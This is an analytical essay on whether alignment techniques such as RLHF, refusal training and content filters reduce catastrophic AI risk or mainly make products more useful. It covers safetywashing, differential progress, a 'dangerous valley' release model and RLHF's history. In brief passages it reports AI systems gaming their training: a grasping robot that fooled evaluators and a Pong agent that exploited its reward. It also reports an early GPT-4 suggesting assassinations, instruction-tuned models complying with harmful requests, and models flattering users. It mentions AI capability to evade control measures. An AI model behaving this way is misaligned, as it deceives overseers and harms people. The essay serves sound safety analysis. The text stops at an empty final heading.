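# Do alignment techniques reduce catastrophic risk, or mainly make AI products more useful?

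## What it means for a safety technique to improve a product or reduce risk

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers intend. Developers of chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems want this because it makes the systems easier to sell and less likely to cause a disaster. People disagree about how far the alignment work that improves a product also reduces the risk of disaster. The answer matters because governments and charitable foundations fund alignment research in the hope of preventing catastrophes, and AI companies cite their own alignment work as evidence that they can handle powerful systems responsibly.

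### Catastrophic risk and its two routes

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass casualties or to a lasting loss of human control. There are two main routes to such an outcome. One is misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm and an AI system makes the harm easier or larger. The other is the system itself doing something dangerous that nobody wanted. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of danger: these two, competitive races, and poor safety practice inside organisations. Races and poor practice also make both routes more likely, since a developer racing a rival has less time to test.

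The standard example of misuse is a biological weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens, and they argue that AI assistants could multiply that number many times. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In April 2026 an international group of experts warned that AI progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026).

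Harm caused by an AI system's own actions is harder to picture. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This could involve an open struggle between people and machines. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slow loss of control, in which people gradually hand control to groups of AI systems. The systems start to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later, when it may be too late to take it back.

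Lawmakers have had to turn these ideas into thresholds. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the developers of the largest models, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

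- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition sets a low bar compared with the pandemics and human extinction that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. Yet the slow handover of control would probably fall outside the definition, because it involves no single incident. The definition also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025, *SB 53*).

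Other official lists look similar. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers adds radiological and nuclear threats and harmful manipulation, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Commercial usefulness

Commercial usefulness is whatever makes a system more valuable to paying customers or easier to deploy. That includes reliability and protection of the seller's reputation, which can determine whether a product is released or stays on the market. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar give an example in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an essay from the first years of consumer chatbots. Meta released a language model called Galactica a couple of weeks before ChatGPT appeared, but withdrew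 it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. They think the models of that time were already capable enough for many consumer uses, but that offensive output kept them off the market.

### Four techniques

Instruction tuning is further training of a language model, on examples or human ratings, so that it does what users ask. After its initial training, a model has only learned to continue text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, notes that making such a model bigger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent. The best-known form of instruction tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a second model trained to predict human preferences.

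Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer judges harmful. The aim is to let a company sell a model that can answer a wide range of chemistry questions without also helping customers make nerve gas.

A content filter is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Bengio and colleagues place filters in a second line of defence, outside the model, for cases where its training fails. This second line is needed because users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

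Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain, predict or monitor its behaviour. It could improve safety by revealing problems that a model's outward behaviour can hide. For example, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) note in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that it could help detect whether a system is being deceptive.

### Where the two effects coincide and where they part

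An assistant that ignores instructions is of little use to a customer, and it is also unlikely to stay under human control once it can act on its own. Guest and colleagues argue that a system that follows its developer's intentions more closely is more useful, less likely to pursue goals that nobody wants, and more likely to refuse a user seeking a bioweapon. A single technique often improves both usefulness and safety. For example, researchers have used RLHF to make models better at summarising text and to make them decline harmful requests.

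Developers have not separated the two aims in practice either. GPT-3, the model that InstructGPT replaced, tended to veer into descriptions of violence and make things up, and Fortune (2022) described InstructGPT as OpenAI's progress on "these alignment problems". Both faults would put off customers and worry safety researchers. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for outside programmers using its language models, and called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

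A safety technique can improve a product without reducing catastrophic risk when customers care about something on which no catastrophe depends. A swearing filter, for example, protects a brand but does not prevent pandemics. A technique can also reduce risk without making the product more useful. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that better methods for detecting dangerous behaviour hidden inside a system can greatly improve safety without improving the system's ability to write code, and few customers would pay extra for them.

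The same technique can make a product more useful or reduce risk, depending on what the developer trains for. Guest and colleagues recount that OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible to users, and only afterwards to make it harmless. The early version, which OpenAI never meant to release, was unsafe because it followed instructions extremely well. When an outside tester posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating specific leaders of the field and gave reasons for each.

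Reducing catastrophic risk also takes a more reliable technique than improving a product does. A product's success depends on its ordinary behaviour with ordinary users, and a company can survive the occasional customer who tricks a chatbot into insulting him. With catastrophic risk, rare failures matter most. Narayanan and colleagues compared the first case to content moderation on social media, where a single lapse usually does little damage, and the second to software security, where a single lapse can be catastrophic and irreversible. They argued that RLHF had largely solved the problem of toxic output reaching unsuspecting users, but that nobody should rely on it against catastrophic risks until there are fundamental breakthroughs.

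Their argument is about misuse, and it assumes adversaries who can train their own model or pay someone to strip the safety training out of an existing one. They treat the danger from the system's own actions as moot because, they argue, well-resourced malicious people will be a threat well before any rogue AI is. That seems too quick, since a technique that fails against a determined attacker might still keep a system from doing harm when nobody is attacking it. They do allow that the comparison with content moderation may no longer hold as AI systems gain autonomy.

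### Three questions that people run together

Two people who disagree about whether a technique is "really" safety work may simply be answering different questions:

1. Does the technique lower the chance of catastrophe from a given model?
2. Does it change how fast or how widely developers build and deploy AI?
3. Would someone have developed it anyway?

Measuring a technique's effect on a given model means comparing that model with and without the technique, while keeping the users and everything else the same. A fair assessment must also identify which route to catastrophe the technique affects, since success against one is no evidence about the other.

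Whether a safety technique reduces risk also depends on how people respond to it, since it can change how quickly AI advances and how widely it is used. Guest and colleagues point out that a developer who sees less risk in a system will feel comfortable deploying it in a wider range of cases, and that a more useful system brings in money for training the next one. Company policy can also link safeguards directly to deployment. If a model would substantially contribute to one of the catastrophic scenarios in Meta's policy, its release depends on safeguards, so a safeguard that works also helps clear the model for release.

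A technique can make each AI system safer and still increase overall risk if it leads companies to deploy more systems. Suppose, for illustration, that each deployed system has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and that companies deploy ten. The overall chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If a new technique halves the risk of each system, but customers like the result so much that companies deploy thirty, the overall chance rises to 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. If companies deployed only fifteen, it would fall to about 7.2%. The effect on overall risk therefore depends on how many systems companies deploy, which no test of the model can measure.

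The counterfactual effect of work on a technique is the difference the work makes compared with what would have happened without it, so it depends on whether someone else would have developed the technique anyway. This is more a question about the person or institution deciding what to do than about the technique. Guest and colleagues put it to public and charitable funders. Companies already have strong incentives to make their systems useful, so a grant for alignment work that mainly increases usefulness may only replace work that a company would have paid for. If a company would have built the same filter eight months later, the grant only made the filter available eight months earlier, which may be worth having but is worth much less than the filter itself.

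A developer's budget does not settle whether a technique improves a product, reduces risk or does both. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers (45% in the reference case), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%), so that computing power used for one is unavailable to the others. This division makes the trade-off tractable and suits research that does not affect the current product. It fits RLHF badly, because one training run can serve customers and change the risk at the same time, and someone has to decide which category to count it under.

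### Safetywashing

A developer who makes that decision has an obvious reason to call its work safety. The usual word for presenting capability gains or ordinary product work as safety gains is "safetywashing". The term entered the debate about AI risk through *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong on 1 July 2022 that adapted the environmentalists' word "greenwashing". The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. According to Scholl, who warned that his source was hostile to the company, Chevron spent little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. He expected that as AI alignment attracted money and attention, more people would similarly have reason to make their projects look more relevant to it than they were. His example was a new company that planned to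 train AI models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

A commenter under the post remembered hearing the word often among people working on AI ethics in 2018, though Scholl replied that he had searched for it before writing and found little. A month later, an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022), made a similar complaint. It asked listeners to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties. It argued that AI safety worked like that, with the people building more powerful systems poorly separated from the people trying to make them safe.

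Scholl thought safetywashing could be sincere and do some good. He guessed that the hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels help the environment slightly, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. A technique can likewise reduce risk modestly and still come with an inflated claim. Hendrycks and colleagues later described a version that involves capabilities, in which a company improves a model's reasoning and advertises the result as better adherence to human values. The claim is true only in the sense that people prefer correct reasoning, and the main effect is a more capable system. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in the benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety.

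By 2023 critics of safetywashing had turned to the harm it does. The mildest harm is confusion. "Safety" comes to cover so much that researchers, donors and job-seekers lose track of which problem they are helping with, and some support work they would have avoided if they had understood it. False security is worse. Guest and colleagues warn that people who wrongly believe the risks are low may skip precautions such as licensing the most advanced AI development. Safetywashing also gives companies less reason to pay for expensive safety work, because they can win public approval with the label alone.

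Accusations of "safetywashing" can be unfair, though. A critic of greenwashing can check a company's carbon emissions, but AI researchers disagree about what would make an advanced system safe, so people can easily use "safetywashing" as an insult for any research programme they think is misguided. A team that trains a chatbot not to produce racist text, because such text does harm, is making AI safer in the ordinary sense of the word. Someone misrepresents that work when they present it as evidence that a catastrophe has become less likely.

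## The argument that useful safety work can raise overall risk, and the replies

Safety work can be sincere, honestly labelled and technically successful, and still increase overall risk. The usual worry is that a technique that makes today's AI systems safer could also speed up the development of much more powerful ones. People would then have less time to prepare for them, which may add more risk than the technique removes.

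### Why the order of technologies matters

The worry comes from an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development. Bostrom thought that people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, more than whether they arrive at all. He argued that people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers could obtain such weapons, because it is extremely hard to stop a technology spreading once many people have it.

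In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed the idea into a principle for governments and others who shape research. Some technologies make a dangerous technology safer, some defend against it, and some are less risky substitutes for it, as low-emission power sources are for coal. A government can speed up their development even when it cannot stop the dangerous technology.

Differential progress in AI is progress on safety relative to progress on general capability. Safety research can achieve its goals and still fall behind by this measure. If researchers learn to oversee systems twice as complex as today's while developers build systems ten times as complex, the oversight problem has grown.

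### Dual use as a ratio

A capabilities externality is a side effect of safety work that makes AI systems more capable or speeds up their development. Most practical alignment work, including RLHF, has such side effects. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a technique improves safety for each month that it brings powerful AI closer than to ask whether it is "dual use", meaning that it advances both safety and capability.

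In an invented example, a technique cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points but brings powerful AI forward by two months. Each lost month raises the chance by 0.3 points, because other researchers, regulators and campaigners would have used that month to reduce the danger. The two lost months therefore add 0.6 points, and the technique raises the risk by 0.1 points overall. It would lower the risk only if each lost month added less than 0.25 points. Someone who agreed on every technical fact but thought a lost month added only 0.1 points would conclude that the same technique lowers the risk by 0.3 points.

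Guest and colleagues recommend that public and charitable funders use a similar ratio, favouring work that reduces large-scale risk a lot compared with how much more useful it makes AI systems. Their candidates include training systems not to seek more power than a task requires, detecting when a system starts to behave in a novel way, and deliberately producing small examples of dangerous failures to study. Some reviewers of the paper disagreed with these candidates, which suggests that even specialists find the ratio hard to estimate. A funder with enough money will run out of the best candidates and should then fund work with a middling ratio.

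The ratio tends to get worse inside an AI company. A researcher may join hoping to find a project with a very good ratio, fail to find it, and settle for one that is just good enough to describe favourably to friends. Some alignment researchers therefore think companies are a better place for people who have many ideas and drop them easily than for people committed to a single big idea.

### How alignment work can backfire

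Guest and colleagues describe four problems that could make alignment work increase large-scale risk. The first, the relative progress problem, is that this work can speed up AI development. A more useful system brings in money to build its successor and attracts rivals. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out. Engineers also use AI systems to build the next ones. Safetywashing can divert grants to capability research, most easily when a large funding programme defines safety loosely. A warning that AI could be catastrophically dangerous also advertises how powerful it could be. Concern about large-scale risk was partly why the founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic set up their companies.

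Some of these effects are probably small. Guest and colleagues point out that many people are already trying to build more capable systems, so an accidental insight from safety research may add little, and that AI's potential already gets plenty of publicity. To limit the other effects, they suggest that applicants for funding explain in detail why a project specifically reduces risk, and that outside experts look for flaws in the explanation. They also suggest sharing some findings only with people who are building safeguards. Such secrecy stops other scientists from checking a finding or building on it, and they concede that it will often be the wrong choice.

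Alignment work can also give people a false sense of security. A system may learn to look well behaved instead of behaving well. In one early case, a robot being trained to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people evaluating it. A technique may also work on current systems and fail on more capable ones. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have benefited from Microsoft releasing its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, without using the available alignment techniques to improve its behaviour. Sydney made many people aware of alignment problems and did little harm, while a better-behaved chatbot might have reassured them about future systems on which the same techniques would not work.

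The argument for leaving an embarrassing fault unrepaired holds only when the fault does little harm and the lesson reaches people who can act on it. Guest and colleagues propose more straightforward remedies. Outside auditors should assess high-risk systems, because they have less reason than the developer to find a system safe. Researchers should say whether they expect a technique to keep working as systems improve. Developers should keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a model after release, for example by running it on their own servers instead of publishing its weights, the numbers that define it.

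Guest and colleagues describe a "bad principal problem", in which the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts, is malicious. Better alignment makes this problem worse because it makes the system more obedient. A totalitarian government, for example, might rely on an obedient system for mass surveillance when it would hesitate to rely on an erratic one. More alignment work cannot solve this, but governments can deny malicious actors access to large computing clusters, developers can stop them from stealing the weights of existing models, and society can repair the weaknesses that misuse would exploit. In 2023, Guest and colleagues thought that protecting existing models mattered more than preventing malicious actors from training their own, because training one of the most powerful systems cost tens of millions of dollars and copying one cost very little.

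### The dangerous valley

The dangerous valley problem can arise without mistakes or malice. A developer deciding whether to release a system weighs its own gains and losses, but most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A safety improvement to a very unsafe system can therefore make the developer willing to release it while it is still far too dangerous for everyone else. Guest and colleagues describe the valley without numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose releasing a system is worth 10 to its developer, and an accident would cause losses of 100 for the developer and 900 for other people. If *p* is the probability of an accident, the developer's expected gain from release is 10 − 100*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 10%. The expected gain to society, including the developer, is 10 − 1,000*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 1%.

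| Probability of an accident | Developer's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | No | 0 |
| 5% | +5 | Yes | −40 |
| 2% | +8 | Yes | −10 |
| 0.5% | +9.5 | Yes | +5 |

Cutting the probability of an accident from 20% to 5% is a large technical success, but it leaves society 40 worse off. A further cut from 5% to 2% leaves society 30 better off, even though the system is still in the valley. In this model, safety work does harm only when it leads a developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Once the system is on the market, every further reduction in accident risk helps. The valley is therefore a poor argument against making existing products safer. It is a much better reason to ask what a company will do with a system that has just become safe enough to sell.

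The example also assumes that only the developer gains from the release. If customers gained a further 50, society would gain overall at any probability below 6%, and the first improvement would produce a net gain of 10 instead of a net loss of 40. Guest and colleagues suspect that developers capture much of the value of their systems without bearing an equivalent share of the risk, but did not try to measure either share. Without those figures, nobody can say whether the valley exists for a real product or how wide it is.

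Several remedies would lower the developer's threshold for release. A licensing regulator could refuse releases when the probability of catastrophe is between 1% and 10%. Under a Windfall Clause, a developer would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high level. If that left the developer with a gain of 5 instead of 10, it would release the system only if the probability were below 5%. A law that made the developer pay for all the harm would lower its threshold to society's 1%, although no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Guest and colleagues also want to limit how many actors can build or steal the most powerful systems, since any one of them could take everybody into the valley.

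This all assumes that the developer knows the true probability. If it is 20% but the developer believes it is 5%, the developer releases the system and society's expected loss is 190, so false security is worse than the valley itself.

Guest and colleagues expect that people can reduce all four problems enough for alignment research to be highly beneficial, and they do not conclude that funders should abandon it. Most alignment researchers seem to agree that dual-use work can be worth doing. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that about 70% of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers rejected the idea that alignment research should not be done if it has some chance of advancing capability. The title refers to the alignment tax, which is the loss in performance, money or time from using a safety technique, and which is negative if the technique produces a net gain. The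 survey respondents had a stake in the answer, since a strict rule against dual-use work would stop many of their own projects.

### Speeding up AI that can do safety research

In 2026 researchers debated a bolder proposal to speed up certain AI capabilities on purpose because alignment research needs them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), a team from Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued for it in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They argued that once AI systems can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, the systems may produce far more of it than people could alone. Much then depends on how early AI systems reach that level, compared with when they acquire the most dangerous abilities.

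AI companies train models most effectively where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Much of the work on aligning and governing AI offers no such check, so people have to rely on argument. Cooper and colleagues built three tests of the skill this requires, which they call conceptual reasoning. For the largest, they wrote or collected 560 short statements of a position and 1,461 arguments against them, covering philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. A model rates the strength of the arguments, and the researchers compare its ratings with their own. Another test checks for inconsistency, such as giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which, for example, someone has accurately predicted what the model will do or the model is dealing with copies of itself. On the combined index, random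 guessing scores 0, and the researchers put the practical ceiling at about 91. The best model they had tested by August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

Opponents of the plan argue that it isn't worth the risk when less risky safety work looks just as promising, though they don't say it is certain to do harm. They disagree with its supporters about how much a month of delay is worth, whether anyone can improve the skills that alignment needs without improving other skills, and what AI companies would do anyway.

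### How much speed costs

Some safety work takes calendar time however capable AI assistants are. A campaign to pause AI development and a bill in Congress both need people to persuade other people. Opponents argue that someone trying to pass a bill would gain little from getting AI models six months early, while AI companies would gain a great deal. Some theoretical research is also hard to speed up because each idea depends on the one before it, so ten researchers can't do ten years of one researcher's work in a single year.

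Supporters reply that this leaves out the work that AI systems would do. Ten months of research at twice the present speed produce more than fifteen months at the present speed, so a shorter wait can still allow more safety work. This holds only for work that AI can speed up, and only if people can trust the results. Current models flatter users and sometimes mislead them, and a subtly wrong answer to a question about alignment is hard to catch because there is no quick way to check it. Opponents therefore expect untrustworthy systems to be the main obstacle, and would rather work on that problem directly. Supporters think current models behave well enough to be useful now. They point out that recent Claude models are much more helpful with alignment experiments than earlier ones, thanks to ordinary improvements in capability.

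Another argument is that faster AI progress now reduces danger later by using up an overhang. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computing power or unexploited ideas, that could let AI leap forward suddenly when somebody puts it to use. If developers use up the stock early, later progress would be slower and less dangerous. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, disputes this reasoning. Different people used it to defend faster algorithmic progress, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, and each assumed that something else would slow progress later. If they all succeed, very little is left to slow it. The best remaining candidate was the difficulty of making more chips, but the sums that investors now spend on AI have weakened that constraint. AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first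 nine months of 2025.

An overhang may still exist in a particular case, but it is a poor general excuse for speeding up AI progress. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture asked for a much higher standard of evidence. It argued that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI above 10% should regard faster public progress as plainly bad and accept it only in extreme circumstances. The essay on overhangs, by contrast, does not confidently claim that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. It mainly criticizes people who promised to put alignment ahead of capability but tended to produce the opposite.

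### How separable the skills are

Opponents of the 2026 plan say that AI systems are bad at both alignment research and inventing new AI methods for much the same reasons: the systems reason poorly about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Fixing either weakness would speed up both kinds of research. Asking a model to "think step by step", for example, looked like a harmless way to get better answers, and the same idea later contributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and were a large advance in capability. *What just happened?* similarly argues that a programme to automate alignment research a few years earlier could easily have invented reasoning models, particularly if it had concentrated on conceptual reasoning.

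Supporters accept that a new training technique developed for one skill usually helps with others, but they think training data carries over much less. One of them compares the plan to teaching AI models Ainu, an endangered language of Japan. A speaker of Ainu could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them noticeably better at it in English. Similarly, someone could record philosophers' discussions to train models on, or write careful instructions for grading answers to philosophical questions. Experiments can usually settle questions in AI engineering, unlike questions about what an AI system ought to value.

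The analogy is a little generous, because a language is mostly a new way to express skills that a model already has, while better judgement about difficult arguments might be useful almost anywhere. The index scores partly support each side. Cooper and colleagues found that some companies' best models on many outside benchmarks were not their best on the index, so conceptual reasoning is not simply general capability. But the scores of companies' leading models have also risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, as one would expect if general progress also improves conceptual reasoning. A more direct test would be to train a model on conceptual questions alone and measure how much better it became at AI research. At least one opponent has said that good examples of narrow improvements, made without a general method that others could reuse, would be a reason to reconsider.

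Even a perfectly separate skill might not favour safety. The personal blog post *Define, measure and improve reasoning qualities* argues that better conceptual reasoning would help a safety researcher but would also help a misaligned AI system take control, and that nobody has explained why it should help the researcher more. Supporters worry less about slightly improving general abilities than about teaching a model something dangerous that no company is trying to teach it, such as how to find flaws in the measures people use to control AI systems. An outsider could have a large effect there because nobody else is working on it.

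### What would happen anyway

The reverse is true of general abilities, on which AI companies already spend so much that a small outside team may add almost nothing. One rough estimate from the debate over dual-use work is that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. In other words, the average safety researcher would contribute less than a tenth as much to capabilities as the average AI researcher. That may well be true of most projects, but the average is not very reassuring if one project in a thousand produces an advance as large as reasoning models.

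This argument makes a large difference to the earlier example of the technique that brought powerful AI forward by two months. If companies would soon have found the same improvement themselves, so that the technique brought powerful AI forward by only half a month, the risk it adds would fall from 0.6 points to 0.15, and it would reduce risk by 0.35 points overall. But if companies would also have developed the safety side of the technique soon afterwards, the 0.5-point benefit shrinks too. If the benefit and the added risk shrink in proportion, the ratio between them stays the same and the work matters less. The argument makes a technique look better only if companies would have developed the capability without the safety.

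Opponents of the 2026 plan also question whether two of its supporters' claims are compatible. Supporters say that outsiders can easily improve conceptual reasoning, and that companies have already made the easy gains in general capability. Both claims are unlikely to be true if conceptual reasoning and general capability overlap heavily. Supporters reply that the overlap is not large, but their redundancy argument then depends on the two being separable.

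The claim that somebody else would do it anyway is also unreliable when many people make it at once. *What just happened?* describes how alignment researchers helped to build large language models and chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of them thought that a rival would do the same if they held back, but the likely rivals employed people who reasoned the same way. Each may have been right that holding back alone would change little, but together they could still have brought on a race that many of them feared. The essay compares them to investors who know that a market is a bubble and plan to sell before it bursts. It advises choosing as though deciding for everyone who is likely to reason similarly. Conjecture likewise does not consider it a sufficient excuse that someone else may soon do similar work.

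Companies are already using AI to automate research, so it also matters which kind of research AI will speed up first if nobody intervenes. A commenter on the forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI...* predicts that it may be alignment research. The commenter expects a period when AI systems excel at tasks that take hours but fail at those that take months, and thinks this would hold back capability research more, because many areas of alignment research can proceed in short tasks. Others expect the reverse, because developers can ultimately judge capability by revenue and can try again after a failure. They have to judge alignment by human opinion, which may be wrong, and they might not get a second chance after a serious failure. If this second view is right, deliberately improving the AI skills that alignment research needs would fill a gap that companies are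 likely to leave, but the lack of reliable tests would make it harder to know whether the effort had worked.

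## Instruction tuning and human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the longest record of any technique in the debate over whether alignment work reduces risk or mainly improves products. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI developed it as a first step towards aligning much more powerful systems. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which drew Google and Microsoft into open competition over AI.

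### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with a language model that has only learned to continue text. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps that became standard.

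The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

The second step uses comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers written by a model. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The researchers used the pairs to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y₁* and a rejected answer *y₂*, the loss is

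loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, *y₁*) − *r*(*x*, *y₂*) )

where *r* is the score and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training makes the average loss as small as possible. Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 3 and 1. It is then predicting that a rater would prefer the first with probability σ(2), or about 88%. If the rater did prefer it, the loss is only 0.13. If the rater chose the other answer, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the two scores towards the opposite order.

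This formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. A high score means that raters would probably prefer an answer to the alternatives, but no particular score means that an answer is safe.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The tuned model from the first step writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. It tries to maximise the average value of

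*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) )

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model from the first step would have given it. The second term penalizes drifting away from that starting model. The reward model learned from fairly ordinary answers, so its scores for very strange ones are unreliable. Without the penalty, training would push the model toward strange answers that happen to score well.

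β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, if one answer scores one point higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^(1/β). This factor is about 7 if β is 0.5 and about 22,000 if β is 0.1, so with a small β even a slight error in the reward model can dominate the result. The InstructGPT researchers also added a third term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text well, because the first version had lost some of its earlier skills.

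### What the reward measures

The reward estimates which answer a paid rater would prefer. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI. The researchers said they had aligned the model with a specific group of people, not with human values in general.

That target suits a product well, because customers usually like the answers that raters like. It is less suited to preventing catastrophes, because raters see the text of an answer and have to guess what somebody will do with it. The InstructGPT researchers at first asked raters to mark answers as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation. They also told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first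 in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

Raters cannot see why a model gave an answer, so an honest model and one that has learned what raters want to hear can earn the same score. Raters also cannot reward a truth they don't recognise. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) warned that its reinforcement learning had no source of truth, and that the chatbot was too wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

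This problem should get worse as models improve. Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he did not think RLHF would scale. RLHF relies on people being able to tell which of two answers is better, and a sufficiently capable system will give answers they cannot judge.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Training on human feedback began with tasks that people can judge easily but cannot specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot cleaning a table, where nobody knows how to write a formula for a clean table in terms of the robot's sensors. A robot trained on a slightly wrong formula can satisfy the formula without doing what its owner wants. The paper links this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values.

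In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as giving the system the true score. The project showed that training on human judgement could take little enough of people's time to be practical, which many researchers had doubted.

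Christiano and colleagues also found an early example of a system satisfying a learned reward in the wrong way. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this. That remedy depends on raters noticing the fault, which is easy in Pong.

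InstructGPT applied the method to a commercial language model in 2022. Raters preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. The effects on truthfulness and offensive text were more mixed.

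| What the researchers measured | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Made-up information when the answer should rely on a supplied text | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers on the TruthfulQA test | About twice as frequent |
| Toxic answers when told to be respectful | About 25% fewer |
| Toxic answers with no such instruction | About the same |
| Toxic answers when told to be toxic | Many more |
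| Social bias | No significant improvement |

The three results on toxicity make sense together because the tuned model was better at doing what it was told, whether that was good or bad. The researchers thought its greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause real-world harm. This version of the technique therefore probably made a given model slightly more dangerous in cases of misuse, although GPT-3 was too weak for the difference to matter much.

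The alignment tax, meaning the performance a model loses through alignment training, was small for InstructGPT. Its first version did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but extra training on ordinary text recovered most of the loss. On the tasks OpenAI's customers had, tuning improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger would have, and tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* concludes that, at least for those tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. The researchers also wanted a low tax for safety reasons, because people have a reason to use an unaligned model if the aligned one performs worse.

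ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI used the same method on a newer model, GPT-3.5, and added conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. By then, people working on AI safety were arguing about whether they should have helped build it.

### The 2023 dispute

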